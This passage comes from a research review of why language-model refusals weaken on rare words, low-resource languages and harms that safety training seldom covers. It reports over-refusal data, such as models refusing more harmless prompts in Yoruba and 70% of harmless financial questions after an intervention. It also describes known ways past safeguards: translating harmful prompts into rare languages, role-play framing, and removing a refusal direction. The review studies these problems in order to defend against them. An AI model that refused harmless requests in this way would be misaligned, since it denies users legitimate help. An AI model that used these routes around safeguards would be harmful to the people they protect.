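However, this protection covers only what the model doesn't know, and models know many rare words. In tests by Singh and colleagues, even small models defined most of the uncommon English words on the list. Refusal can also weaken much faster than ability, as it did when Azizi and colleagues halved the number of loops. Using rare words is different from reducing a model's depth, but the result shows that a model can lose part of its refusal behavior and still give competent answers.

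Partly understanding a harmful term may make a model less safe than not understanding it at all. If *In-Context Representation Hijacking* is right about mixed meanings, a model can understand a term well enough to answer but too weakly to refuse. It might also work out the meaning while writing, after the point where it would normally refuse. The robot study found that models seldom reconsider once they have started a task. Only 12 of 214 safety refusals came mid-task, and in 11 of those the warning sign had been visible from the start.

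Users can also supply the missing knowledge. Someone might paste in a technical document about an obscure substance and ask the model to simplify the steps or correct the calculations. The model then needs general skill and the facts in the document, but no prior knowledge of the substance. Similarly, the models that Rayeed and colleagues tested could use contraindications stated in a passage.

A model's ignorance also doesn't protect anyone when the model acts instead of explaining, because a robot arm can do the same damage whether or not the model controlling it can identify what it is holding. In the robot study, the most common failure was that a model misidentified an object and so did not detect the hazard. GPT-6 Sol did not even identify the doll as human-shaped.

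In the warfarin example, the danger comes from the model's failure to link the obscure brand to ibuprofen. The user has no harmful aim and needs only a warning, not expert help. The model can still write a fluent, reassuring answer, and the user may take the painkiller because of it.

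## Do refusals fail more often in rarely seen languages?

Languages provide the best natural experiment on rarity, because translation can keep a request's meaning the same while moving it from a language that makes up much of the training data to one that hardly appears in it. This is harder to do with single words, because a synonym often changes the meaning, as it did in many of the prompts that Zhang and colleagues reworded.

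Developers seldom publish how much text they use in each language, so researchers often estimate it from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) calls a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive and low-resource if it makes up less than 0.1%.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate one cause, because a model has seen few of a rare language's words, knows its grammar less well and has probably had little safety training in it. Any of these could explain why a model refuses a request in English but not in Khmer.

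### The first findings

In 2023, Yong and colleagues translated harmful English prompts into other languages and gave them to GPT-4. According to a 2026 review by Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, the translations got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time in low-resource languages and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. In 2024, Deng and colleagues published MultiJail, a set of 315 harmful English prompts that native speakers translated into nine other languages. They found that harmful answers were about three times as likely in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. Shen and colleagues found that models also followed instructions less reliably in low-resource languages, so the failure to refuse could be part of a more general weakness.

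For *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) machine-translated 572 harmful test prompts into 13 languages. Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B complied with fewer than 10% of the prompts in English, but with 57% to 83% in Yoruba. The models seem to use much the same refusal direction in every language. Removing the direction computed from English prompts raised Gemma's compliance in Yoruba from 57% to 87%. The researchers attributed the language gap to the models' internal states for harmful and harmless prompts lying closer together in languages other than English.

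### Refusals in 23 languages

Aziz and colleagues extended this dataset to 23 languages and tested the same three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in the seven medium-resource languages, and 43.9% in the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba).

Results within each group varied a lot. Gemma refused 86% of harmful prompts in Swahili, while Qwen refused 4% in Amharic. Refusal rates also didn't always rise with the amount of text in a language. Llama refused 57% of harmful prompts in Japanese, a high-resource language, but 77% in Hebrew, which has less text.

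The table shows how the averages changed from high-resource to low-resource languages. The last two columns give sensitivity ($d'$) and the criterion ($c$), the two measures from signal detection theory.

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% → 28.8% | 0.9% → 13.5% | 3.4 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 0.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% → 70.3% | 1.7% → 10.1% | 3.7 → 1.8 | 0.3 → 0.4 |
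| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% → 32.5% | 0.6% → 5.9% | 3.5 → 1.1 | 0.8 → 1.0 |

These values are rough because they come from averages over several languages, but sensitivity fell sharply in all three models while the criterion hardly moved. The models refused fewer harmful prompts but more harmless ones, so a greater reluctance to refuse can't alone explain the change.

### A weak signal and a fixed threshold

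When a model answers a harmful request in Khmer, it may have failed to notice the harm, or it may have noticed and not acted on it. To tell these apart, Aziz and colleagues gave each prompt $x$ a harmfulness score:

$$s(x)=h_k(x)\cdot v$$

Here $h_k(x)$ is the residual stream at the prompt's last token in layer $k$, and $v$ is a direction from harmless to harmful prompts. They computed $v$ from the high-resource languages only, the same way other researchers compute a refusal direction. For each model, they chose the layer where removing $v$ reduced refusals most (layer 15 in Qwen, 20 in Gemma and 10 in Llama).

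The models registered harm to some degree even in low-resource languages. In most languages, a random harmful prompt outscored a random harmless one more than 85% of the time, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far above the 50% expected by chance. But harmful prompts in low-resource languages scored lower on average than those in high-resource languages.

Some invented numbers show why this matters. Suppose that harmful prompts in English score 10 on average and harmless ones 2, that both vary with a standard deviation of 2, and that the model refuses whenever the score is above 7. If the scores are normally distributed, the share of prompts it refuses is:

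$$P(\text{refuse})=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{average score}-\text{threshold}}{\text{standard deviation}}\right)$$

The model refuses $\Phi(1.5)$, or 93%, of the harmful prompts and 0.6% of the harmless ones, where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution below $x$. Suppose the average scores in Khmer are 6.5 for harmful prompts and 1 for harmless ones. With the same threshold, the model would refuse only 40% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of harmless ones, even though a random harmful prompt would still score higher than a random harmless one 97% of the time. With a threshold of 4 for Khmer, it would refuse 89% of harmful prompts and 7% of harmless ones.

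A lower threshold can help only if harmful and harmless prompts score differently, because otherwise any threshold would refuse equal shares of both. Aziz and colleagues found that one or two harmful and harmless examples in the target language were often enough to set a noticeably better threshold. With so few examples, resetting the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction for that language. Adding $v$ to the residual stream also restored many refusals, although low-resource languages needed more of it.

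A lower score doesn't fully explain the results. In the Khmer example, the model refuses fewer harmless prompts than in English, but the real models refused more of them in low-resource languages. Part of the increase comes from Yoruba, where Qwen refused 40% of harmless prompts and Gemma 30%. Without Yoruba, the average for low-resource languages is 6.5%, still well above the roughly 1% in high-resource languages. The models may have refused some prompts because they couldn't understand them.

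The scores may also overstate how well the models recognize harm. The harmful prompts come from collections of dangerous requests and the harmless ones from a general set of instructions, so they differ in topic and vocabulary. A model could tell many of them apart after understanding only a word or two. On multiple-choice exam questions in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba, the three models scored 23% to 35%, where guessing would give 25%. Yet Gemma, which scored 29% in Swahili, refused 86% of harmful Swahili prompts and only 1% of harmless ones.

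### What recalibration leaves unexplained

Aziz and colleagues used their finding to develop a fix. A small classifier uses the model's internal state to classify each prompt as harmful or harmless. The method then adds the harmfulness direction for harmful prompts and removes it for harmless ones. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language, the method raised refusal of harmful prompts in low-resource languages from 43.9% to 67.2%, and refusal of harmless ones from 9.9% to 12.7%. Another method, AdaSteer, given the same examples, made Llama refuse 83–93% of harmful prompts but also 79–92% of harmless ones.

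The examples mattered most for Llama. When Aziz and colleagues used only data from high-resource languages, Qwen and Gemma improved, but Llama refused less selectively than it had without any repair.

The models still did not refuse about a third of harmful prompts. In Gemma, the classifier had mistaken 94% of these for harmless prompts. In Qwen, it had correctly flagged 68% of them, but the model did not refuse even after the method added the direction. Llama's failures were split evenly between these two types. The most extreme case was Qwen in Amharic. The classifier flagged 84% of the harmful prompts, but Qwen did not refuse more than half of those flagged, which amounted to 52% of all harmful prompts.

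A misplaced threshold can't explain those cases. The added signal may have been too weak for some prompts, or the later layers may have been unable to turn it into a refusal in Amharic. The judge also counted garbled or irrelevant replies as non-refusals, so some of these failures may have been harmless nonsense.

A harmfulness score that is too low partly reflects a fault in how the model represents the request, even if enough of the signal remains to be useful. The paper's title therefore oversimplifies by calling these failures of action, not representation.

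### The gap in larger and newer models

The language gap has nearly disappeared in several leading models. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) repeated the MultiJail test on 13 models, most of them from 2025 and 2026. Across all models, 22.2% of answers were unsafe in high-resource languages and 24.5% in low-resource ones (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese), a difference that was not statistically significant. The table shows nine of the models.

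| Model | Unsafe answers in low-resource minus high-resource languages (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 | −1.5 |

Lee and colleagues say in summary that the gaps are within one point for all frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their figures support this for OpenAI and Anthropic, but not for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. A small gap doesn't mean a model is safe, since it can give unsafe answers equally often in every language.

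Aziz and colleagues tested two of the same models and found much larger gaps. Llama's refusal rate was 51 points lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, and Gemma's was 24 points lower. The choice of languages explains some of the difference between the studies. Swahili is the only low-resource language in both, and it was Gemma's best low-resource language in the tests by Aziz and colleagues. The studies also measured different things. Aziz and colleagues measured refusals, and a garbled answer counts as a failure to refuse even though it may be harmless.

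### When Korean prompts draw less harmful answers

The main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS* found a gap in the opposite direction. Lee and colleagues gave 14 models 1,235 harmful tasks in English and Korean, on subjects such as weapons, terrorism and fraud. The prompts used manipulative tactics such as role play. Judges checked each answer against a list of harmful details, weighted from 1 to 3 by severity:

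$$r=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of a detail and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer contains it and 0 if not. If a task lists three details with weights 3, 2 and 1, an answer containing only the first scores 0.5, and a refusal scores 0. The researchers multiplied the average score by 100.

Answers to Korean prompts scored about 10 points lower on average. On tasks that did not mention any particular country, 12 of the 14 models gave less harmful answers in Korean. The models also refused more often in Korean, but this explained only part of the difference. When Lee and colleagues looked only at prompts that a model had answered, 12 models still gave significantly less harmful answers in Korean.

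The wording of the prompts seems to explain much of this. Red-teamers had refined them over many attempts against models from American companies, and translation may have spoiled tactics that relied on English phrasing. When Lee and colleagues reduced the prompts to short, direct requests, the average difference between the languages shrank to 0.9 points. Five leading closed models still complied less often in Korean, by an average of 4.5 points, but five leading open models complied more often, by 6.0 points.

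The greater caution in Korean also extends to harmless requests, which were refused up to about twice as often as in English. Korean is far from rare, and Aziz and colleagues place it in their middle group, so we can infer little from these results about languages such as Khmer.

Even large models can identify a manipulative tactic while reasoning and still comply. Lee and colleagues had an AI model read the reasoning from cases where changing the language or setting changed whether a model complied. It found this pattern in about a third of them.

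### Apparent safety from failure to understand

A model can give few harmful answers in a language because it barely understands the language. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (Anyanwu, Lemofouet et al., 2026) tested this with 400 harmful prompts in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, which shares many words with English. Native speakers rated whether each answer in a sample was harmful and whether the model had understood the prompt.

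| Model | Refused (English / Pidgin / Yoruba) | Harmful answer (English / Pidgin / Yoruba) | Understood (English / Pidgin / Yoruba) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% / 8% / 0% | 34% / 46% / 11% | 82% / 50% / 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 34% / 27% / 1% | 13% / 28% / 1% | 99% / 87% / 8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 47% / 37% / 1% | 18% / 23% / 41% | 50% / 55% / 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 69% / 67% / 55% | 13% / 12% / 6% | 98% / 98% / 92% |

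Qwen3 gave harmful answers least often in Yoruba, but this doesn't show that it was safest there, because it understood only 8% of the Yoruba prompts and refused 1%. Llama and Qwen3 both gave harmful answers most often in Pidgin, which they understood less well than English but much better than Yoruba. This fits the idea that partly understanding a request can be more dangerous than not understanding it at all.

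Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all of the Yoruba prompts and still refused 55% of them, so a model can understand a low-resource language well and keep most of its refusals. The clearest contrast is GPT-4o mini, which apparently understood most of the Yoruba prompts but almost never refused them and gave harmful answers to 41%.

The ratings of understanding may be unreliable. Raters scored GPT-4o mini as understanding Yoruba better than English, which is hard to believe. It refused 47% of the English prompts and was rated as understanding 50%, so the raters may have counted some refusals as failures to understand. They must also have counted some answers as harmful that showed no understanding, because Llama's rate of harmful answers in Yoruba was higher than its rate of understanding. Llama sometimes just repeated the prompt, which might have counted as harmful if the prompt contained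 abuse.

In the study by Aziz and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B failed to refuse 79% of harmful Yoruba prompts. Most of those replies were probably of little help, because its Yoruba comprehension was so poor in the test by Anyanwu and colleagues.

In *AFRIGUARD*, Azime, Alabi and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in a larger set of prompts covering ten African languages. Models often failed to help with unsafe requests because their replies were incomplete, off-topic or barely readable, which the researchers call incidental non-assistance. A test that checks only whether the user got help would count these replies as safe.

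The results also varied widely between models. A judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored how well each answer handled safety, for both harmful and harmless requests. The newer GPT-5.6 Luna scored 96.7 out of 100 in the African languages and 98.8 in English, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 32.2 and 76.0. Llama also scored only 8.4 for language quality in the African languages, compared with 74.1 in English, so its low safety score is hard to separate from its poor command of the languages. The judge may also have favored GPT-5.6 Luna, which belongs to the same model family.

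### Why the results conflict

Model size probably explains only part of the differences between models. The largest gaps mostly come from models with fewer than ten billion parameters, but Mistral Large 3 has 675 billion parameters and a gap of 8.8 points on MultiJail, while Gemma 2 9B has almost none. The mix of languages in training and the amount of multilingual safety training probably matter too. Leading models tend to be larger, newer and better trained in many languages, and companies rarely disclose enough to separate the effects of these factors.

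Models of similar size can also fail in opposite ways. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2026) tested two small models in 11 languages besides English. Llama 3.1 8B refused too few harmful requests, while Qwen2.5 7B refused too many harmless ones in all 11 languages. A study that only measures refusals of harmful requests would miss the second problem.

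Translation can distort the comparison. Al Sahili and colleagues used AI models as translators, some of which refused to translate harmful requests. About 1.2% of the translations they checked were still in English. Aziz and colleagues used Google Translate and compared the original prompts with versions translated back into English. The similarity for harmful prompts was 96 out of 100 for French and 88 for Khmer. A bad translation might hide the harm or make a request incomprehensible. But bad translations can't explain the whole gap, because the original MultiJail study found a large gap with translations by native speakers.

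The choice of judge can matter even more. Aziz and colleagues' main judge, GPT-4o mini, counted 57% of Llama's answers to harmful Japanese prompts as refusals, while Qwen3Guard counted 65% and PolyGuard 95%. So Japanese may not be the exception it seems to be. The low-resource gap depends less on the judge. Switching to Qwen3Guard changed each model's average refusal rate by less than 4 points in the four low-resource languages they compared.

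*LSR* (Faruna, 2026) shows how several of these problems can combine. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful prompts in English but only 35–55% in Yoruba, Igbo, Hausa and Igala. However, the test had only 14 prompts per language and mostly recognized refusals by English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could miss a refusal written in Hausa. The English prompts were also blunt, while many in the other languages presented the request as history, folklore or role play. The drop could be real, but this test can't show how much of it comes from the language.

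Longer interactions may weaken the effect of language. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested three models in seven languages as agents that carry out tasks over several turns. The models were not consistently more willing to assist with harm in languages other than English. Gemini 3 Flash was more vulnerable in French, Ukrainian and Urdu than in English, but Qwen3-Next was less vulnerable in Hindi and Telugu.

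### From rare languages to rare words

Research on languages supports the idea that unfamiliar input can weaken the refusal signal, at least in smaller models, but gives much less support to the idea that the signal appears in later layers. Aziz and colleagues read the harmfulness score at one layer per model, chosen using high-resource languages. If harm becomes readable a few layers later in Khmer, a late signal would look weak in their measurements. Comparing scores across all layers could distinguish a late signal from a weak one.

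A request in Khmer is also unfamiliar throughout, whereas the warfarin question contains one obscure name in an otherwise ordinary English sentence. In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee and colleagues made a comparison closer to the warfarin case. They kept the prompts for 670 tasks in English but replaced American people, places and institutions with Korean ones. All 14 models gave less harmful answers to the versions with Korean details. The models may have been more careful, or they may have known less of the specific information about Korean targets that the judges were looking for.

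Some individual cases showed the opposite pattern. Claude Opus 4.5 refused a request involving al-Shabaab, a well-known terrorist group, but treated the same kind of request about a Korean criminal network as fiction. Llama 4 Maverick refused to plan a smuggling route from Mexico to the United States, but planned one from China to Korea.

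## Does safety training carry over to harms it rarely covered?

Safety training is more likely to include examples about al-Shabaab than about a little-known Korean criminal network. No developer could write examples for every group, substance and scheme users might ask about. *SafeSwitch* (2025), which describes a way of steering models toward refusal, calls collecting every type of unsafe data impractical. A model's safety on rare subjects therefore depends on how far it generalizes from the subjects its training covered.

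Safety training is tiny compared with pretraining, the first and longest phase of training. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, filtered 600 billion tokens of pretraining text for harmful content. By contrast, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave models safety training with 1,000 harmful requests and 9,000 harmless ones. Companies presumably use more examples, but rare harms can still slip through. If one kind of harm makes up a share $p$ of all harmful requests, the chance that $n$ random examples miss it is:

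$$P(\text{missed})=(1-p)^n$$

If a harm comes up in one of every 10,000 safety training examples on average, a set of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of missing it. With 50,000 examples, the chance falls below 1%, but the set would still include only about five examples of that harm, while pretraining may have included thousands of documents on the subject.

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt described this imbalance in 2023 and called the resulting failures mismatched generalization. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) summarizes their idea by saying that a model's general abilities come from extensive data and transfer well to new cases, while safety training uses limited data and tends to overfit to the patterns in it. Such gaps have appeared with unusual text formats that models could read but had little safety training in. Wei and colleagues also described a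 second cause of failure, a conflict between being helpful and being safe, which can arise even on subjects that safety training covers well.

Mismatched generalization implies that risk is greatest for subjects that are common in pretraining but rare in safety training, because the model can help competently but has learned little restraint. If a subject is rare in both, the model's ignorance limits the harm. Counting how often a word occurs on the web can't distinguish these two cases.

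### One mechanism for several kinds of harm

If a model handled each kind of harm separately, safety training on malware would do nothing for requests about poisons. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, found that the ability to write harmful answers is at least partly shared. They collected harmful answers from Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen2.5 models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, after disabling the models' refusals. For each weight $W$ in a model, they then estimated how much it contributed to those answers:

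$$I(W)=W\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial W}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the harmful answer. Setting $W$ to zero changes the loss by roughly $-I(W)$, so a strongly negative score means that the model relies on this weight to write the answer. Orgad and colleagues averaged the scores over many answers and set the weights with the most negative averages to zero, except those that also mattered for ordinary tasks.

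This removed only 0.0005% to 0.001% of a model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with eight billion. With refusals disabled, Llama's answers became 82% less harmful with a drop of at most 5 percentage points on a trivia test, and 97% less harmful with a drop of at most 10. Removing the same number of random weights of similar size had almost no effect.

The researchers tested for transfer by choosing weights using one category of harm and measuring how removing them affected another. The categories were malware, physical harm, privacy violations, hate speech and adult content. They first excluded examples that belonged to both categories, such as a request for malware that steals personal data. Removing the weights chosen for any one category substantially reduced harmful answers in the others. For instance, removing the weights for malware also reduced hate speech, which has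 little to do with code.

But all five categories are standard subjects of safety training, so none is rare. The study also measured the ability to write harmful answers, not the tendency to refuse, which depended on largely different weights. A model could therefore use the same mechanism to write about obscure and notorious harms, yet refuse only the notorious ones.

Translated requests come closer to testing rare cases. Orgad and colleagues used English examples to choose which weights to remove, but removing those weights also made answers in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese 68% to 93% less harmful, depending on the model. In English, the reduction was 85% to 88%. Harmfulness scores averaged at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1 before the removal, so these percentages reflect small differences.

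Broad transfer can also make models refuse harmless questions. After the removal, Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. The researchers attribute this to the questions' similarity to requests that models learn to refuse, such as those about insider trading.

### Carrying safe behavior over to new tasks

*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) reports that training models to stay within an authorized allowance, even when exceeding it was advantageous, transferred broadly. The training still reduced violations when the names, documents, tools and wording of the permission changed. It also worked when each account had its own limit, although training had used only one overall limit. When the permission expanded, the models used the larger allowance, so the training had not simply made them more cautious overall. But the new tasks kept the same basic rule, and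 a rare harm may fall under a rule the model was never trained on.

*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) gives more reason for concern. Models learned by imitating either a safe or an unsafe teacher in drone navigation and customer-management work. They copied both teachers about equally well on the training tasks, but were considerably worse at copying the safe one on new tasks. A plausible reason is that acting safely requires knowing a task's dangers, which differ from task to task. A model could then be competent at a rare task and still miss its hazards.

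*Multilingual Refusal Alignment* (2026) found that English-only safety training did not ensure safety in other languages, even for the same categories of harm. This is consistent with the language gap in smaller models.

Variety in the training data seems to help. *SafeSwitch* tested a component that makes a model refuse. Training it on either of two collections of harmful requests also improved safety on the other collection. Training on the more varied collection transferred better, and training on both worked best. The collections may differ in other ways, so variety is only the most likely explanation.

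### Learning a stock phrase

Safety training often teaches models to refuse with a stock phrase. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues collected two chat models' answers to 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions. The most common five-word opening accounted for about 1% of answers to harmless instructions, but more than 20% of answers to harmful ones. Half of Llama 3 8B's answers to harmful instructions began with "I cannot provide information".

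The researchers then trained a model to answer harmful prompts in one of three ways: with a fixed refusal, a fixed sentence unrelated to the prompt, or a response written for that prompt. The model learned both fixed sentences almost perfectly within about 100 training steps. As expected, it never matched the individual responses as closely, because the test measured word overlap and a good explanation of why a request is harmful can be worded in many ways.

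A second measurement avoids this problem. The size of a training example's gradient shows how strongly the example pushes the model's weights to change. For four harmful prompts, the fixed refusal produced a gradient of size 58.6 in the model's output layer, the unrelated sentence 54.4 and the individual responses only 7.3. The fixed refusal was thus about as far from what the model would have written as the unrelated sentence was, while the individual responses were close to it. But fixed refusals are also shorter, and the researchers say this comparison can't separate the effects of length, fit to the prompt and closeness to the model's usual language.

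Despite learning so quickly, the model did more than memorize the prompts it saw, since it also gave the fixed refusal to harmful prompts outside the training set. The unrelated sentence spread to new harmful prompts just as fast, so this generalization did not depend on understanding refusal. The model must have been applying some distinction between harmful and harmless prompts, such as the one Weng and colleagues detected in base models. Safety training may only need to attach an output to that distinction.

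A simple model shows why this kind of learning can be broad and fragile at once. Let $s(x)$ be the harmfulness score of a prompt $x$, let $b$ be a threshold, and let $\sigma$ be the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability:

$$P(\text{refuse})=\sigma(s(x)-b)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x)-b)}}$$

If training adjusts only $b$, a few examples are enough to make the model refuse anything with a high score, including harms missing from the examples. But later training can shift $b$ just as easily. Suppose a common harm scores 8, a rare one scores 5 and safety training sets the threshold at 4. The model refuses the common harm 98% of the time and the rare one 73% of the time. If later training raises the threshold to 6, the rates fall to 88% and 27%. The refusal rate falls much more for the rare harm because its score was closer to the original threshold. None of these experiments sorted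 harmful requests by how common their subjects were, so this is only a prediction.

### What later training erases

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it on more examples to suit their own purposes. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues fine-tuned their safety-trained models on 10,000 harmless instructions and then gave them harmful requests from a standard test set. The table shows how often the models gave harmful answers before and after fine-tuning.

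| Model | Safety training with fixed refusals | Safety training with individual responses |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 49.3% → 74.8% | 28.8% → 58.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 23.9% → 86.5% | 10.5% → 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 41.9% → 79.8% | 35.1% → 60.6% |

Models trained on individual responses were safer than those trained on fixed refusals both before and after the extra training, but afterward both groups gave harmful answers to more than half of the requests. Individual responses clearly reduced the loss of safety only in Llama. In Qwen, the rate of harmful answers rose by 30 percentage points with individual responses and by 26 with fixed refusals, so the models trained on individual responses remained safer only because they had started with a lower rate.

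Stock refusals can still be useful during later training. *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) compared kinds of safety examples that developers can mix into fine-tuning data. It found refusals particularly effective at preserving safety and suggests that this is because they give the model a clear, direct signal. If safety depends on a simple link between harm and refusal, repeating that link should help maintain it, at least for the harms in the examples.

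Further safety training may also do more than teach a model a stock phrase. Orgad and colleagues applied their method to successive versions of OLMo 3 7B, with refusals disabled and a loss of at most 10 points on the trivia test. Removing the selected weights made answers 39% less harmful in the version trained on example answers, and 94% less harmful in the version also trained on comparisons between better and worse answers. The later stage seems to have separated harmful writing from the model's other abilities, as well as teaching it when to refuse. It is unclear whether the comparisons caused this or more training of another kind would have done the same.

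### Teaching about harm during pretraining

Maini and colleagues tried to build safety into pretraining, where it could cover many more subjects. They scored web text from 0 for safe to 5 for the most harmful. They had a language model rewrite texts scored 1 to 3 to explain the risks. It turned texts scored 4 or 5 into dialogues in which one speaker refuses a request and gives reasons. They then made educational texts about ethics from these dialogues. They also inserted a warning tag into harmful passages so that the model being trained would learn to distinguish them from other text.

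They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters in this way and then gave each one ordinary safety training. After that, nearly all attempts to get harmful answers failed. The differences appeared once they fine-tuned the models on harmless math problems.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests that succeeded after math training |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
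| With rewritten harmful texts added | 33.6% |
| With refusal dialogues also added | 25.1% |
| With texts about ethics also added | 20.0% |
| Full method, including warning tags | 8.4% |

The result for the safest text is the most relevant to rare harms, because filtering made harmful subjects rare in pretraining. The model became slightly less safe, and Maini and colleagues conclude that a model needs some exposure to harmful material to learn how to respond to it. However, the two models compared were small and differed by only five points, and filtering also removes much harmless information about sensitive subjects.

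A method based on web text covers far more subjects than a list of prompts could, but subjects that are rare on the web remain rare in the training data. If only ten pages mention some harm, the training data will include about ten rewritten pages on it. The classifiers that score the pages also have to detect the harm, and they might give a score of 0 to a page that uses an obscure name for a dangerous substance.

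Synthetic data can avoid the first problem. A developer could list 10,000 kinds of harm and generate five examples of each, so that obscure harms get as much coverage as notorious ones. The total would be 50,000 examples, the same as in the random sample, where most examples would cover a few notorious harms. The list would still leave out harms that nobody had thought of, and the model that generates the examples may know little about the rarest ones.

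### Judging the answer instead of the request

A model trained to refuse has to decide whether to answer from the request alone. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) argues that this training teaches a model when to refuse but not what makes an answer unsafe. OpenAI's o3 fully answered a technically worded question about pyrotechnics, then refused a request for the same information when it was worded more suspiciously.

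Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, rewards a model for the safety and helpfulness of its answer. Both scores run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

$$r=h\cdot s$$

A fully helpful but dangerous answer has $h=1$ and $s=0$, so it gets no reward. A bare refusal might have $h=0.1$ and $s=1$, for a reward of 0.1. An answer that explains the general principle, leaves out the dangerous details and suggests a safer route might get 0.6. The model therefore learns to give as much help as it safely can.

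The researchers trained two otherwise identical models, one with this reward and one to refuse, and tested them on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users. The first model was safer on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on clearly harmless or malicious ones. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behavior, human reviewers rated 90% of the first model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the model trained to refuse. They judged the first model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

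Unsafe answers also became less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also a stronger model in other ways, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the training method.

This approach plausibly has an advantage for rare subjects. A model might not recognize an obscure name in a request, but the dangerous part of its answer would consist largely of ordinary words for steps, quantities and equipment. If it has learned not to write such details, it can avoid giving a harmful answer without having identified the danger in advance. Yuan and colleagues did not sort their results by how common the subjects were, so the results don't show whether this happens.

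The advantage is smaller when an answer is dangerous because of what it leaves out. A reply that approves the obscure painkiller without mentioning the risk of bleeding may contain no forbidden detail. To penalize it, the grader would need the information that the brand contains ibuprofen and that the patient takes warfarin.

### Reasoning as extra depth

Models that write out their reasoning before answering could overcome some of these limits. Because a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers, a concept that settles late may come too late for a decision made in the middle of the network. Writing adds more passes. If a model with $L$ layers writes $T$ tokens before it begins its answer, the longest chain of processing steps grows from $L$ layers to:

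$$L\,(T+1)$$

A 32-layer model that writes 100 tokens of reasoning before it answers uses 3,232 layers instead of 32. But the extra passes make a late concept available to early layers only if the model writes something that depends on it. Otherwise, a concept that settles at layer 25 can't be used at layer 12 of any later token. Once the model has named the obscure brand's ingredient, the word "ibuprofen" enters the next pass at the first layer, and every layer can use it.

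The argument therefore holds only if the model can identify the concept by its last layer, writes the result down, and still acts on it when it begins its answer. Reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned, although it may lead the model to detect that it lacks information about what the brand contains.

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a training method that relies on such reasoning. Developers start with a reasoning model that has had no safety training, add the relevant safety rules to each prompt, and have the model reason about them before answering. They then delete the rules from the prompts and train the model on the reasoning and answers, so that it learns to recall the rules by itself. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward answers that follow the rules.

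OpenAI says earlier methods fail because models must respond instantly and must infer the rules from labeled examples. Written rules could help with rare harms even without the additional forward passes that reasoning provides. A rule against helping people make weapons covers obscure weapons as well as famous ones, provided the model recognizes them as weapons. OpenAI reports strong generalization to safety situations unlike those in training, but its announcement gives no figures. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* found that training models to reason about the safety of each request improved their resistance to unfamiliar attacks. Both methods combine reasoning with explicit guidance, so their success doesn't show that the additional forward passes caused the improvement.

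*Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) tested deliberative alignment on six small models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, that learned safety reasoning from larger ones. The small models learned to reason in the same style but kept some unsafe behavior from before the training. The researchers then sampled eight answers to each harmful request. For many of the requests that had first produced an unsafe answer, more than half of the sampled answers were safe.

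This pattern suggests that the models' decisions were close to the threshold between safe and unsafe answers, where small differences in reasoning could change the result. If the models had been unable to identify the concept, they would rarely have answered safely. The unsafe answers were also internally more similar to the original model's answers. Choosing the answer least similar to the original model's reduced successful attacks by 28% to 35% on three tests, but lowered scores by 8% on math and 11% on general knowledge.

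### Losing the refusal before the answer

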